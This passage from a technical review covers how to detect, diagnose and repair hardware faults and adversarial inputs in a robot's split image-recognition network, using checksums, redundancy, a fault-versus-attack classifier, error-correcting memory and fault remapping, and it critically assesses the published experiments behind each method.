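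Many chips add up the products in 32-bit registers and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues report that checking the sums before rounding makes the test about 1,000 times finer. An accelerator that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32-bit registers does no rounding before the final step, so the sums must match exactly. This makes matrix checksums a much better choice than range checks for an 8-bit Head, provided software can read those registers.

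Hardware errors may also be smaller than the ones researchers usually inject. When Napolean and colleagues flipped bits in the registers during a multiplication, the resulting error was often only 2–9% of the size of a typical entry in the product. Their method located every error they wrote into a finished product, but it located only 55% of these smaller errors before they made it more sensitive.

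If the software computes its checksums from weights that are already corrupted, the check passes even though the result is wrong. Storing the column sums of the original weights avoids this and reduces the computation needed for each frame. Ma and Bloom point out that checksums can be stored in the same unprotected memory as the weights, so the stored sums need protection too.

### Checks on activation functions

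Between matrix products, a network passes each value through an activation function, such as the sigmoid, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Matrix checksums do not cover this step. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) checks it with a mathematical identity. For the sigmoid, y/(1 − y) must equal eˣ if y is correct.

The software can check a sigmoid output y by testing whether y/(1 − y) equals eˣ. For x = 1, the correct y is 0.731, and 0.731/0.269 is 2.72, which matches e. An attacker with a laser can make the processor skip the instruction that turns x into −x. The sigmoid then comes out as 0.269, the ratio is 0.37 instead of 2.72, and the software raises an alarm. The check takes little extra computation because the processor computes e⁻ˣ by summing a series, and it can reuse the same terms with different signs to get eˣ.

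The simulations introduced one to six errors into those terms, including flipped bits, stuck bits and skipped instructions. MAED caught 92–99.9% of them for the sigmoid and for tanh, a similar function. Detection rates were lowest when a single term was missing or random.

The overhead depends heavily on the device. It was 0.13% or less on a small microcontroller, but the unprotected sigmoid took 620 ms there, so almost any check would have added only a small percentage. On a reprogrammable chip, the sigmoid went from seven clock cycles to nine, an increase of 29%. In a complete small network on a laptop's graphics processor, inference time rose by 56% with the sigmoid and 52% with tanh.

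ResNet-50 uses a simpler function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. To check it, MAED computes ReLU for both x and −x and raises an alarm if both results are zero when x is not. This doubles the work of computing ReLU on a microcontroller and misses any wrong result that isn't zero. The simulations did not include this check. MAED also can't detect corrupted weights, because the function still processes the resulting values correctly. MAED is therefore of little use to the robot unless someone is likely to attack the chip with a laser.

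### Running the computation twice

The most general check is to run the whole network twice on the same frame and compare the results. This catches almost any transient error, but it at least doubles the computation and can miss permanent faults and corrupted weights, which affect both runs alike. Running the network on two chips can expose a permanent fault in one of them, but it can expose corrupted weights only if each chip has its own copy. Ahmadi and colleagues note that Tesla's self-driving computers use duplicated hardware.

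Li and colleagues replace the second run with a much smaller checker network. If the two networks' outputs differ, the software runs the main network again and accepts the new result. In their example, the main network is nearly perfect, and the checker is 5% of its size and 92% accurate. The checker adds 5% to the computation, and rerunning the main network on the 8% of inputs where the outputs differ brings the total increase to 13%. A checker 1% of the main network's size with 80% accuracy adds 21%, because it triggers more reruns. In their experiments, the method removed up to 90% of the risk, weighted by how dangerous each mistake was, with about 10% more computation.

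The fault model assumes that the same fault never occurs twice in a row, so the software is likely to accept a wrong label caused by a stuck bit or a corrupted weight. The robot's network is also far from perfectly accurate. If a checker agreed with it on 80% of frames, the robot would have to rerun two frames a second, and each rerun would still have to meet the deadline.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. A range check or checksum on every frame can raise the alarm before the robot acts on the label. A periodic test takes longer. If the robot runs a known-answer test once a second, a permanent fault spoils five frames on average before the next test, and ten at worst. With one test a minute, the test's overhead falls from 10% to less than 0.2%, but the fault can spoil up to 600 frames.

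Periodic tests miss a transient bit flip that affects only the calculation for one frame, because it is gone by the next test. If the flip is in a stored weight, the next hash or known-answer test can still find it. Tests catch intermittent faults some of the time. If a fault is active at random a tenth of the time, one test has a 10% chance of catching it, and it takes 22 tests to reach 90%.

Köylü and colleagues suggest two ways to combine Sigma and Delta. In the first, Delta runs only to confirm an alarm from Sigma. This removes the false alarms, but a transient fault will have gone by the time Delta runs, so the software would dismiss a correct alarm. In the second, Sigma checks every frame for transient faults and Delta runs periodically to detect lasting ones. This avoids dismissing correct alarms but keeps Sigma's false ones.

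| Detector | Transient calculation error | Permanent chip fault | Altered weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watchdog | Only if no label arrives | Only if no label arrives | Only if no label arrives |
| Hash of the weights | No | No | At the next check |
| Known-answer test | No | At the next test, if the input triggers it | At the next test, if the input triggers it |
| Range check | Large errors, at once | Large errors, at once | Large errors, at once |
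| Matrix checksum | At once, if larger than the rounding | Usually at once | Only with sums stored from the original weights |
| Activation check | In the activation function only | In the activation function only | No |
| Second run on the same chip | At once | Often missed | No |

A reasonable combination for an 8-bit Head is a watchdog and exact matrix checksums on every frame, a hash of one layer per frame, and a known-answer test every second. None of these should raise an alarm on a healthy robot, except the watchdog when the link is slow. If the accelerator does not expose its 32-bit sums, the robot will need either a less exact check or a second run to catch transient errors.

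## Finding the cause

An alarm from one of these detectors rarely identifies the cause of the problem. A known-answer test, for example, can fail because of a stuck bit in the accelerator, a flipped bit in a weight or a bug in a recent software update. The robot can narrow down the cause by running six checks in a fixed order, so that the early checks rule out problems that would distort the results of the later ones.

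The full sequence is likely to take longer than the 250 ms the robot has to act on a frame, so the robot should slow down first and diagnose the problem afterwards. The diagnosis requires saved copies of the camera frame and its feature map, and a record of the exact chip model and software version. The robot should save these before it restarts, because a restart can clear both the fault and the evidence of it.

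### Six checks

| Check | A mismatch or failure suggests | A match or pass leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Authentication tag on the feature map | Tampering, damage in transit or a key problem | Anything that happened before the robot tagged the map |
| 2. Hash of the weights | An accidental or deliberate change to the stored model | A corrupted copy inside the accelerator, or a cause outside the weights |
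| 3. Second run on the same processor | A transient or intermittent fault | A lasting fault, a software error, a misleading input or an ordinary mistake |
| 4. Run on another processor | The accelerator, its copy of the weights or its software | The input, the model or something both processors share |
| 5. Known-answer test | A lasting fault or a software error | A fault that comes and goes or needs particular data, or a misleading input |
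| 6. Statistics of the feature map | A hardware fault or a crafted input | Probably an ordinary mistake by the network |

As soon as a feature map arrives, the server can check its authentication tag, a short value that the robot computes from the map with a secret key. A mismatch can come from tampering, from a memory fault that flips a bit of the map after the robot computes the tag but before it sends the map, or from the robot and server having different keys, which would probably cause a mismatch on every frame. If the tag matches, nobody without the key altered the map on the way. The Head may still have computed the map wrongly, since a defective accelerator's output also gets a valid tag.

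The robot then hashes the weights again before any reruns, because a corrupted weight would affect every rerun in the same way. A mismatch could come from an accident or an attack, and comparing the weights with a clean copy can help tell which. A stray neutron usually changes one or a few values at random, whereas a Rowhammer attacker chooses the bit flips that do the most damage. If the robot reloads the weights and they change again, either the memory is defective or an attacker still has access.

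Next, the robot runs the saved frame through the Head again. A different feature map suggests a transient or intermittent fault, provided a healthy robot would produce the same map twice. It should with 8-bit integers, but floating-point results can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and parallel processors may change that order from run to run. In 16-bit floating point, the representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048 while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Comparing floating-point maps therefore requires a small tolerance. If the maps match, the cause is something that repeats, which could be an ordinary mistake by the network.

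Running the frame on the robot's main processor or on the server tests everything specific to the accelerator at once. If the result differs from the accelerator's, the fault could be in the chip, its copy of the weights, or the software that prepares the model for it. This check works only if the second processor has its own working version of the model. *VNDetectBarcodesRequest fails on every frame*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a shop's scanning app that stopped reading barcodes on some iPhone 16e phones because the Neural Engine, Apple's accelerator for neural networks, could not load Apple's barcode model. The developers tried moving the work to the graphics processor, but that failed even on a healthy phone, apparently because iOS did not include the weights for it. Anyone who tried this only on a broken phone would have seen both processors fail and might have stopped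 suspecting the Neural Engine.

A known-answer test rules out the input as the cause. If the test fails, the robot can reload the model and repeat the test. If it then passes, that suggests the copy of the model inside the accelerator was corrupted, like those that Kučerák and colleagues probably corrupted with electromagnetic pulses. If reloading does not help, the next step is a restart, although recovery after a restart is harder to interpret. The barcode phones recovered only when someone restarted them, and one that failed about 37,000 times in a day had no failures days later. The cause could have been a disturbed chip or system software stuck in a bad state.

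The most useful extra test is to run the same stored input on a second robot with identical hardware and software. If the second robot also gives the wrong answer, the cause is almost certainly software. If it gives the correct answer, a hardware fault in the first robot becomes much more likely.

### Software errors that look like hardware faults

In January 2026, a language model running on the developer Rafael Costa's iPhone 16 Pro Max answered "What is 2+2?" with gibberish. According to The Biggish's *iPhone 16 Pro Max Neural Engine produces garbage LLM output*, the same code ran correctly on an iPhone 15 Pro and a MacBook Pro. It still worked on the older phone after Costa updated it to the same major version of iOS. He then turned off the randomness in the model's answers and printed the values inside the network. The first arrays were identical on both phones, but the values differed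 at a later point. There, the first three were 53.875, 62.5625 and −187.75 on the iPhone 15 Pro and the Mac, and 191.5, 23.625 and 173.75 on the iPhone 16 Pro Max, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

Costa inferred that the phone had a hardware defect, probably in the Neural Engine. A new iPhone 17 Pro Max also worked, and Costa concluded that this particular iPhone 16 Pro Max was defective.

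These tests can't establish that, although it may be right. MLX, the Apple software library that ran the model, uses the graphics processor rather than the Neural Engine. More importantly, every device that worked was a different model from the one that failed, so the results fit a bug affecting every iPhone 16 Pro Max just as well as a single defective phone. Some developers think a change to MLX the day after Costa described the problem fixed a bug that made the library treat the iPhone 16 Pro Max as if it had newer matrix hardware. Others doubted that the change affected this phone. A second iPhone 16 Pro Max running the same version of MLX would have been a far better comparison than the iPhone 17.

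Similar reports show how easily a software error can be mistaken for a faulty chip. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1* describes an audio program that produced garbage or crashed on Macs with the M1 chip but worked on newer Macs with the same model and inputs. It had worked on the M1 under the previous version of macOS, and the developers' contact at Apple suspected a bug in system code specific to that chip generation. In *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, subtracting equal numbers gave "not a number" instead of zero, which the poster attributed to Apple's graphics software. Crashes can be just as misleading, as in *Metal GPU Driver Crash on M5 Pro + macOS 26.5*, where a program that needed less than 2 GB failed with an out-of-memory error when the system listed 17.76 GB as available.

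The best clue to the cause is often when and where the errors occur. A software error tends to start with an update and affect every device with the same chip and software version, whereas a hardware defect tends to affect one device and start at no particular time. An operator with a fleet of robots can look for these patterns only if the logs are detailed enough. The barcode developers first reported that other iPhone models were unaffected, then withdrew the claim because their logs had recorded every device as "iPhone". After they improved their logging, they found one occurrence among 42 devices in five days.

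Some software errors appear only with certain inputs, as some chip defects do. *Silent FP16 Overflow in coremltools*, a 2026 forum post, describes several in coremltools, Apple's software for converting models to run on its devices. The Neural Engine computes in 16-bit floating point, where the largest number is 65,504. A function called softplus, log(1 + eˣ), should give almost exactly 12 when x is 12, but e¹² is about 162,755, which is too large for the format. The post reports that the output silently becomes zero for any x above 10.4. Another function adds up exponentials across channels before taking the logarithm, so it overflows at even smaller inputs, those above 7.63 when there are 32 channels.

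The early checks would make this look like a defective accelerator. The weights are intact, the error repeats exactly on a second run, and the main processor, computing in 32 bits, gives the right answer. A known-answer test passes unless the stored input produces a value above the limit. Replacing the chip would not help, because the new one would have the same limit. The fix is to rewrite softplus as max(x, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|x|)), which is mathematically the same but never computes an exponential larger than 1.

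### Recognising a fault or an attack from the feature map

The first five checks cannot detect a crafted input, so one is still possible if they find nothing. They may also miss hardware faults that have already disappeared. The only remaining evidence is the saved feature map, and Esposito and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino have run two experiments to test whether a classifier can identify the cause from it.

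Both experiments used the split ResNet-50 and the same simulated attack, in which an attacker with a copy of the Head keeps altering an image until the label changes. Each step computes the overall size of the feature map, L = ‖H(X)‖, where H is the Head and X the image, and works out how changing each pixel would change L. It then moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that increases L:

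X ← X + ε · sign(∇L)

The attack stops after 300 steps if the label still has not changed.

To simulate hardware faults, the researchers flipped bits in the outputs of the Head's layers, in patterns based on faults in a graphics processor's multiplication units. They corrupted between 0.4% and 10% of the values in a layer and flipped only bits 19 to 31 of each 32-bit number, because lower bits have little effect.

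In the 2025 experiment, Esposito and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell whether a fault or an attack had corrupted a map. Its accuracy ranged from 75.91% to 93.91%, depending on the number of channels in the bottleneck, and was lowest with three channels, the version the robot uses. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The classifier also tended to mistake faults for attacks. The researchers suspected they had used too few images, which seems likely, since they made about 7,800 maps from only 50 photographs.

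This classifier can't detect whether there is a problem, because it treats every map as corrupted. On a healthy robot, it would label every frame as either a fault or an attack.

The 2026 experiment added a third class for clean maps and used 2,500 photographs. Esposito and colleagues took 2,500 maps of each class and used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. For each class they measured the F1-score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of maps assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall R is the share of maps in the class that the classifier finds. They preferred the three-channel version, which had an F1-score of 97.84% and increased the number of operations by 31.07%.

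| Channels | 2025 accuracy, fault or attack | 2026 F1-score, three classes | Clean maps labelled as attacks, 2026 | Extra operations, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not tested | 90.04% | 15.66% | 26.59% |
| 2 | 90.12% | 96.66% | 6.43% | 26.74% |
| 3 | 75.91% | 97.84% | 4.42% | 31.07% |
| 6 | 93.91% | 96.09% | 5.22% | 33.33% |
| 9 | 76.67% | 98.51% | 0.40% | 34.32% |
| 12 | 87.45% | 98.65% | 0.80% | 34.52% |

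The server does the extra work and can run the classifier alongside the Tail, so the classifier need not delay the label. But the researchers counted operations rather than measuring time, so this still needs to be timed on a real server.

They compared their classifier with two existing detectors, which they adapted to split networks. One, by Turco and colleagues, uses simple statistics to detect hardware faults. With three channels, it added only 0.06% to the number of operations but had an F1-score of 66.67%. The other, by Lee and colleagues, detects attacks by measuring how far a feature map is from those seen in training. It had an F1-score of 84.58% but added 178.3% to the number of operations. On these figures, the new classifier is clearly better than both, and it is the only one of the three that distinguishes hardware faults from attacks.

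The comparison with the fault detector is weaker than it looks. The fault detector scored exactly 66.67% with three, six and nine channels. A detector that flags every map gets this score when half the maps are faulty, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. The adapted detector may not have worked at those settings, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about statistical methods that need little computation. With 12 channels, it scored 87.46% with 0.24% more operations, slightly better than the attack detector.

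### How far to trust the classifiers

In both experiments, the simulated attacker alters the camera image rather than data on the link, so encryption would not have stopped either attack. The authentication tag is still the way to detect tampering in transit.

The simulated faults were also large and of one general type. They corrupted at least 0.4% of a layer's output, much more than a neutron usually does. An 8-bit Head would lack most of the bits that the researchers flipped in their 32-bit numbers. The robot's operator would need to train a new classifier on faults in the robot's own accelerator, and smaller faults would probably be harder to recognise.

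In the 2026 data, the values given to the classifier in the three-channel version had a standard deviation of 0.70 in clean maps, 0.74 in attacked maps and only 0.11 in faulty maps. This is puzzling because flips in the high bits often make numbers much larger, so one would expect faulty maps to vary more. The way the researchers scaled the data may explain it. They subtracted a mean from each value and divided by a standard deviation. If they calculated these separately for the faulty maps, a few huge values would have inflated the standard deviation, and dividing by it would have pushed the other values towards zero.

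The paper describes applying this preparation separately to the three datasets, but it also mentions using the training data's parameters, so the actual procedure is unclear. If each class had its own scaling, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the scaling. That wouldn't help on the robot's server, which would have to scale each map before knowing its class. Separate scaling might also help explain why accuracy in separating faults from attacks rose from 75.91% to nearly perfect with three channels, although the extra photographs could be responsible too. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all the maps made from one photograph together when splitting the data. If the researchers didn't do this, they tested the classifier on maps from photographs it had already seen in training.

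Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. For 12 channels, the figure shows the classifier labelling 4.02% of attacked maps as clean, 0.06% as faulty and 86.94% as attacked, a total of 91.02%. The 86.94% is probably a copying error, since 95.92%, the value for nine channels, would bring the total to exactly 100%. If 86.94% were correct, the average F1-score could not reach the reported 98.65% even with perfect results for the other two classes. For three channels, the published percentages give an F1-score of about 96.8%, a point lower than the paper's 97.84%. These discrepancies do not change the overall findings, but they make small differences between versions hard to trust.

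The attack tested was probably easier to detect than a determined attacker's would be. Its algorithm only makes the feature map larger and does nothing to keep it looking normal, although Esposito and colleagues write that the attack makes feature maps as hard as possible to distinguish from clean ones. An attacker who knew about the classifier could change the image to mislead both the Tail and the classifier, but the researchers did not test this.

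The attack would also be difficult to carry out live, because 300 queries at 10 frames a second take 30 seconds, and the robot would have moved by then. A universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, would be more practical. Esposito and colleagues cite a study by Rossolini and colleagues in which attackers produced such patterns with access only to the device's part of a split network. It is unknown whether the classifier would recognise these patterns.

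### False alarms when attacks are rare

The 2026 test set contained equal numbers of clean, faulty and attacked maps, but almost every frame on a working robot is clean. The three-channel classifier labelled 4.42% of clean maps as attacks. At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the robot would get about 1,590 false alarms an hour.

Suppose that an attacker alters one frame in 10,000. That is 3.6 frames an hour, and the classifier recognises 97.96% of them, or about 3.5. The share of attack flags that are correct is then

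3.5 / (3.5 + 1,590) ≈ 0.2%.

A person checking the flags would look at about 450 false ones for each real attack. With nine channels, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.40% of clean maps, which reduces the false alarms to 144 an hour. Still, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

These rates are also uncertain because the test set contained only about 250 clean maps. The 4.42% rate corresponds to 11 false alarms, and the 0.40% rate to one. With 11 false alarms in 250 maps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.7%, or roughly 900 to 2,800 false alarms an hour. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms.

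A fault label looks more trustworthy, since the classifier labeled no clean map as faulty in any of the six versions. But with zero errors in 250 maps, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

The main reason to put the classifier last is that attacks then make up a much larger share of the frames it examines. If it examines only frames that are already suspicious, and half of those are attacks, about 96% of its attack flags will be correct, even if the other half are all clean. The same classifier would be nearly useless if it examined every frame. However, a crafted input does not trigger any of the hardware or link checks, so something else has to flag the frame first, such as a distance sensor that detects an object where the label is "shadow".

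### Voting over several frames

The robot can reduce false alarms by waiting for several frames to agree. Suppose it divides its frames into groups of five and raises an alarm only if the classifier flags at least three. If errors on different frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm for a group is

10 × 0.0442³ × 0.9558² + 5 × 0.0442⁴ × 0.9558 + 0.0442⁵ ≈ 0.08%.

With 7,200 groups an hour, that is about six false alarms an hour. Requiring all five flags would reduce this to about one every 800 hours, but the robot would then miss about 10% of the attacks that last for the whole group.

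But errors on neighbouring frames are correlated. The frames are 100 ms apart and show nearly the same scene, so an unusual shadow that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause one in the next. Suppose that in 10% of groups the five frames are so alike that the classifier gives them all the same label. In those groups, voting over five frames is no more accurate than classifying one.

| Flags needed | Independent errors | Same label throughout 10% of groups | Same label throughout every group |
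| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 6 false alarms an hour | 37 an hour | 318 an hour |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 an hour | 32 an hour | 318 an hour |

The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the benefit disappears. In the middle column, nearly all the false alarms come from the groups with matching labels, so requiring five flags instead of three hardly helps.

Voting over five frames also takes almost half a second, well past the robot's deadline, so the result can help decide what to repair but comes too late to protect those frames. Voting also misses an attack on only one or two frames. Taking votes several seconds apart would make the errors less correlated, but it would miss more short attacks, such as a misleading poster that the robot passes in two seconds. If rain on the lens makes every frame look like an attack, every vote will wrongly report one for as long as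 the rain lasts. The operator can reduce that problem only by training the classifier on the robot's own frames, including wet ones.

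## Repairing hardware faults on the device

If the checks point to a hardware fault, it is rarely clear at first how long the fault will last, so the robot can start with the quickest repair and go further only if the error returns. It runs the computation again, then reloads the weights, then restarts the accelerator, and finally stops using the faulty part.

### Recomputing, clipping and reloading

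Running the frame again repairs a transient calculation error and needs no extra memory. If the Head takes 40 ms, a second run delays that frame by 40 ms, which should still leave it within the 250 ms deadline. Matrix checksums can shorten the delay because they show which layer went wrong, so the robot can repeat only that layer. If the second result fails the same check, a third run is unlikely to help.

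Clipping avoids the rerun by replacing any value outside the limits of a range check with the nearest limit and continuing. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of clipping with three other software techniques on five small image networks. One form, Ranger, takes its limits from a run over 20% of the training images and needs no retraining. The other, Adaptive Clipper, builds the limits into the activation functions and then retrains the network.

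All the faults were simulated. One test flipped single bits in 32-bit weights, and another corrupted clusters of feature-map values, as a defective multiplier in a graphics processor would. The ResNet18 results below show losses as a share of each version's fault-free accuracy.

| Technique | Accuracy without faults | Estimated extra computing time | Loss from a flip in the top exponent bit | Loss at the highest rate of clustered errors |
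| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.72% | None | 39.53% | 18.92% |
| Ranger | 85.72% | 0.65% | 24.76% | 9.78% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 82.59% | 0.30% | 24.22% | 11.27% |
| Limit of 6, applied before normalisation | 77.00% | 0.30% | 49.99% | 8.37% |
| Median of neighbouring values | 76.00% | 0.65% | 15.46% | 26.82% |
| Triple execution with voting | 85.72% | 200% | 0% | 11.89% |

Ranger offers the best trade-off, since it halves the damage from clustered errors with less than 1% more computing and no loss of accuracy on healthy hardware. The researchers estimated computing times from the number of operations and did not measure them. Ranger can't restore the correct value, so much of the damage remains. The benefit also varies between networks. On MnasNet, a network designed for phones, both forms of clipping slightly increased the damage from clustered errors. The median filter was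 worse still, because three of the five networks no longer reached an acceptable accuracy when retrained with it. On an 8-bit Head, clipping would probably achieve much less, because harmful errors there tend to stay within the normal range.

If a bit flips in a stored weight, the robot has to reload the layer whose hash no longer matches before it runs the frame again. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, tested this on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge devices, by flipping stored bits in software. Keeping an intact copy on disk and a checksum for each layer added only 1.6–1.8% to memory use, but reading the copy back took so long that the device missed some deadlines at four frames a second.

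In that test, the researchers injected a burst of flips five times in 50 frames, or 12.5 seconds. On the street, a robot would have one such fault in several thousand years, at the neutron failure rate estimated earlier for the fleet. A few late labels after each fault would hardly matter at that rate, so reloading is a sensible default for the robot.

### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit before the network uses it. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes the usual type, which corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. The memory controller stores extra check bits with each word, recomputes them when it reads the word, and compares the two sets.

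To store the four data bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, the controller puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. It sets the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s. It then sets the eighth bit so that the whole word also contains an even number of 1s, which gives 01100110.

| Check | Positions in the group | Bit 6 flips | Bits 6 and 7 flip |
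| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Passes | Fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails | Passes |
| Whole word | 1 to 8 | Fails | Passes |

When bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, so the controller flips bit 6 back. When bits 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, which would point to bit 1, which didn't flip. But the whole word still has an even number of 1s, which a single flip could not produce. The controller therefore reports an error it can't correct, and the software can reload the weights. Three flips can look like one, so the controller may flip the wrong bit.

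Longer data words need proportionally fewer check bits. According to *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), the standard arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, or 12.5%.

Flips can still build up if the controller corrects only the value it passes on and leaves the wrong bit in memory. Scrubbing prevents this by periodically reading every word and writing the corrected version back. Weights totalling 16 MB occupy two million 64-bit words, so a second random flip has a one in two million chance of landing in the same word as the first. Scrubbing every few minutes would make such a pair extremely unlikely. Scrubbing helps less when one particle flips several neighbouring bits at once, and a permanently stuck bit uses up the single correction available for its word.

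Most harm comes from a few bits, so memory can protect only those. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection* proposes full protection for the sign and exponent, weaker protection for the upper fraction bits and none for the lowest ones. *UniCASE* (2026) applies the same principle to a 16-bit format and also corrects two or three neighbouring flips, with fewer check bits than uniform protection. An 8-bit Head allows a simpler scheme that protects only the biases and other 32-bit numbers. These take up at most about 4% of its storage, so a code with 12.5% overhead would add at most about 0.5% to the total.

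These schemes need suitable memory hardware, which an operator can't add to a finished robot. They also don't protect against errors in the calculations. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026) notes that protecting memory often adds little overhead, whereas protecting the multipliers takes substantial chip area and power.

### Triple redundancy

Triple redundancy covers calculations by producing each result three times and taking the majority. The vote can work on whole labels or bit by bit. If the three results are 00000101, 01000101 and 00000101, the second bit gets two votes for 0 and one for 1, so the output is 00000101. If each result is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

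3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%. As with two runs, a permanent fault or a corrupted weight shared between runs can still spoil all of them. In the Turin comparison, voting removed all the damage from weight flips because each run had its own copy of the weights. With clustered calculation errors in ResNet18, voting did slightly worse than Ranger despite needing three times as much computing.

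*SMART* (Rajappa, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) tested triple execution on a Raspberry Pi 4B running a small digit classifier in a beam of 14 MeV neutrons. In about 12 hours each, the ordinary program had 11 errors and the version with triple execution and voting had 5, a reduction of about 54% for the same exposure. None of the 16 errors changed the predicted label.

This is weak evidence for voting. With so few errors, two identical programs would differ by this much about one time in five. The voting program also needed three runs per label, so it produced only a third as many labels in the same time, and its error rate per label was slightly higher than the ordinary program's. Errors per label matter more than errors per neutron for a robot that has to label 10 frames a second.

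The same problem affects the paper's main proposal, which is to skip every multiplication by zero. Rajappa and colleagues report 44% fewer errors for the same exposure, but the program took about four times as long because checking for zeros stalled the processor. Errors occurred in 49 of 1,647 runs with skipping (3.0%), compared with 11 of 1,892 runs of the ordinary program (0.6%). The runs with skipping also spent an average of 219 seconds in the beam, although the program needs only 18 seconds, and the researchers do not explain the difference. They had no data on crashes.

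Short beam tests can miss failures that appear in longer runs. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, on a reprogrammable chip with triple redundancy in some parts. Accuracy held steady in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped suddenly and sharply in two of the six four-hour runs. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) tested ResNet-20 on another reprogrammable chip. Without saved intermediate values or memory checksums, the study could not determine where the wrong outputs began or which repair would have prevented them.

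NAPER is a variation on triple redundancy for stored weights. Instead of three identical networks, it keeps two networks with the same structure but separately trained weights, plus the sum of each pair of weights. If the two weights are 5 and 7, the stored sum is 12. Suppose a bit flip turns the 5 into 69. The sum no longer matches, a checksum for the layer shows which network changed, and the software restores the weight as 12 − 7 = 5. (With floating-point weights, rounding can leave the restored value very slightly off.)

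The second network is useful even when there is no fault, because averaging the outputs of two different networks is usually more accurate than using one. On the Jetson Nano, NAPER was about 40% faster than triple redundancy, with or without injected flips, and 4.2% more accurate at the tightest deadlines. It missed no deadlines, because it used the healthy network until it had time to repair the other. With MobileNet, a small image classifier, NAPER's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.3%, compared with 57.1% for triple redundancy.

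However, NAPER needs about 201% more memory, and the repair fails if flips affect more than one of the three stored versions of a layer. It also doesn't cover calculation errors. Without faults, the reloading method was as fast as NAPER with MobileNet and needed hardly any extra memory. NAPER therefore makes sense mainly where flips are frequent, or where the extra accuracy would justify a second network anyway.

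### Protecting only the sensitive layers

Triplicating a whole network is wasteful if faults in a few layers cause most of the damage. Debnath and colleagues tested one layer at a time by corrupting one bit in 1% of its values. Faults in the first layer of ResNet18 cut accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 points for the next most sensitive layer. In VGG16 the last layer was the most sensitive, so engineers need to measure each network before deciding which layers to protect.

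ResNet18's first layer has only 9,408 of the network's 11.7 million weights, so storing two spare copies of it would add less than 0.2% to memory use. Running that layer three times would add about 13% to the computation, compared with 200% for running the whole network three times. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes the Aphelios accelerator, which applies a similar approach in hardware by duplicating only critical logic and recomputing the most important outputs on a small spare array.

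A device with two accelerators can also run the sensitive layers on the more reliable one. Debnath and colleagues developed RAPID-DNN, which chooses this division before deployment by searching for the best balance of latency, energy use and accuracy under faults. They simulated five networks divided between two accelerators, with transient bit flips in 16-bit numbers. When 10% of values had a flipped bit, RAPID-DNN's divisions averaged 57.30% accuracy, compared with 47.49% for divisions chosen only for speed and energy use. RAPID-DNN's divisions had 2.38% higher latency and used 3.34% more energy.

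Natural faults rarely corrupt close to 10% of a network. With 1% corrupted, the gain was only 0.48–1.26 percentage points. It is also unclear why moving a layer helped. Both simulated accelerators used the same number format, and the paper describes no difference in their fault rates, so a given fault should do the same damage on either.

*AFarePart*, an earlier version from the same group, reports larger gains. With a 20% chance of flipping each of the four lowest bits in 16-bit weights and inputs, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 69.2%. Across the three networks tested, latency rose by about 9.7% and energy use by 4.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with RAPID-DNN, where flips in the same four bits had almost no effect on any network. The experiments used different images and fault rates, but such small numerical changes should not reduce AlexNet's accuracy so much.

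AFarePart can also search for a new division while the device is in use, if accuracy falls by more than a set amount. The robot has no correct labels for its camera frames, so it would have to measure accuracy on stored test images. Both methods exclude permanent faults, so while they may make a device less sensitive to temporary errors, they don't show that it could work around a broken part.

### Working around permanent faults

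The device first has to find the broken part. *FLARE* (2026) uses specially designed inputs to identify the faulty multiplier in a systolic array in one test. *Safe-NEureka* runs tests with known results when the array would otherwise be idle, so the tests don't slow the network.

The simplest workaround is to set the faulty multiplier's output to zero, which has the same effect as pruning the weights assigned to it. In a 16 × 16 array, each multiplier handles about 0.4% of the weights in a large layer. Losing them is usually much less harmful than adding a large error to every sum, but some of those weights may be important. If the hardware allows it, the robot could instead stop using the whole column. This preserves every weight, but the same work takes about 6.7% longer on the remaining 15 columns.

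Remapping keeps the array at full speed. The software rearranges the weights so that the least important ones fall on the faulty multiplier, and reorders the next layer's inputs to match. Some accelerators also have spare units. In HyCA, another design that *Safe-NEureka* describes, the main array keeps running and produces some wrong results while spare units compute the correct ones.

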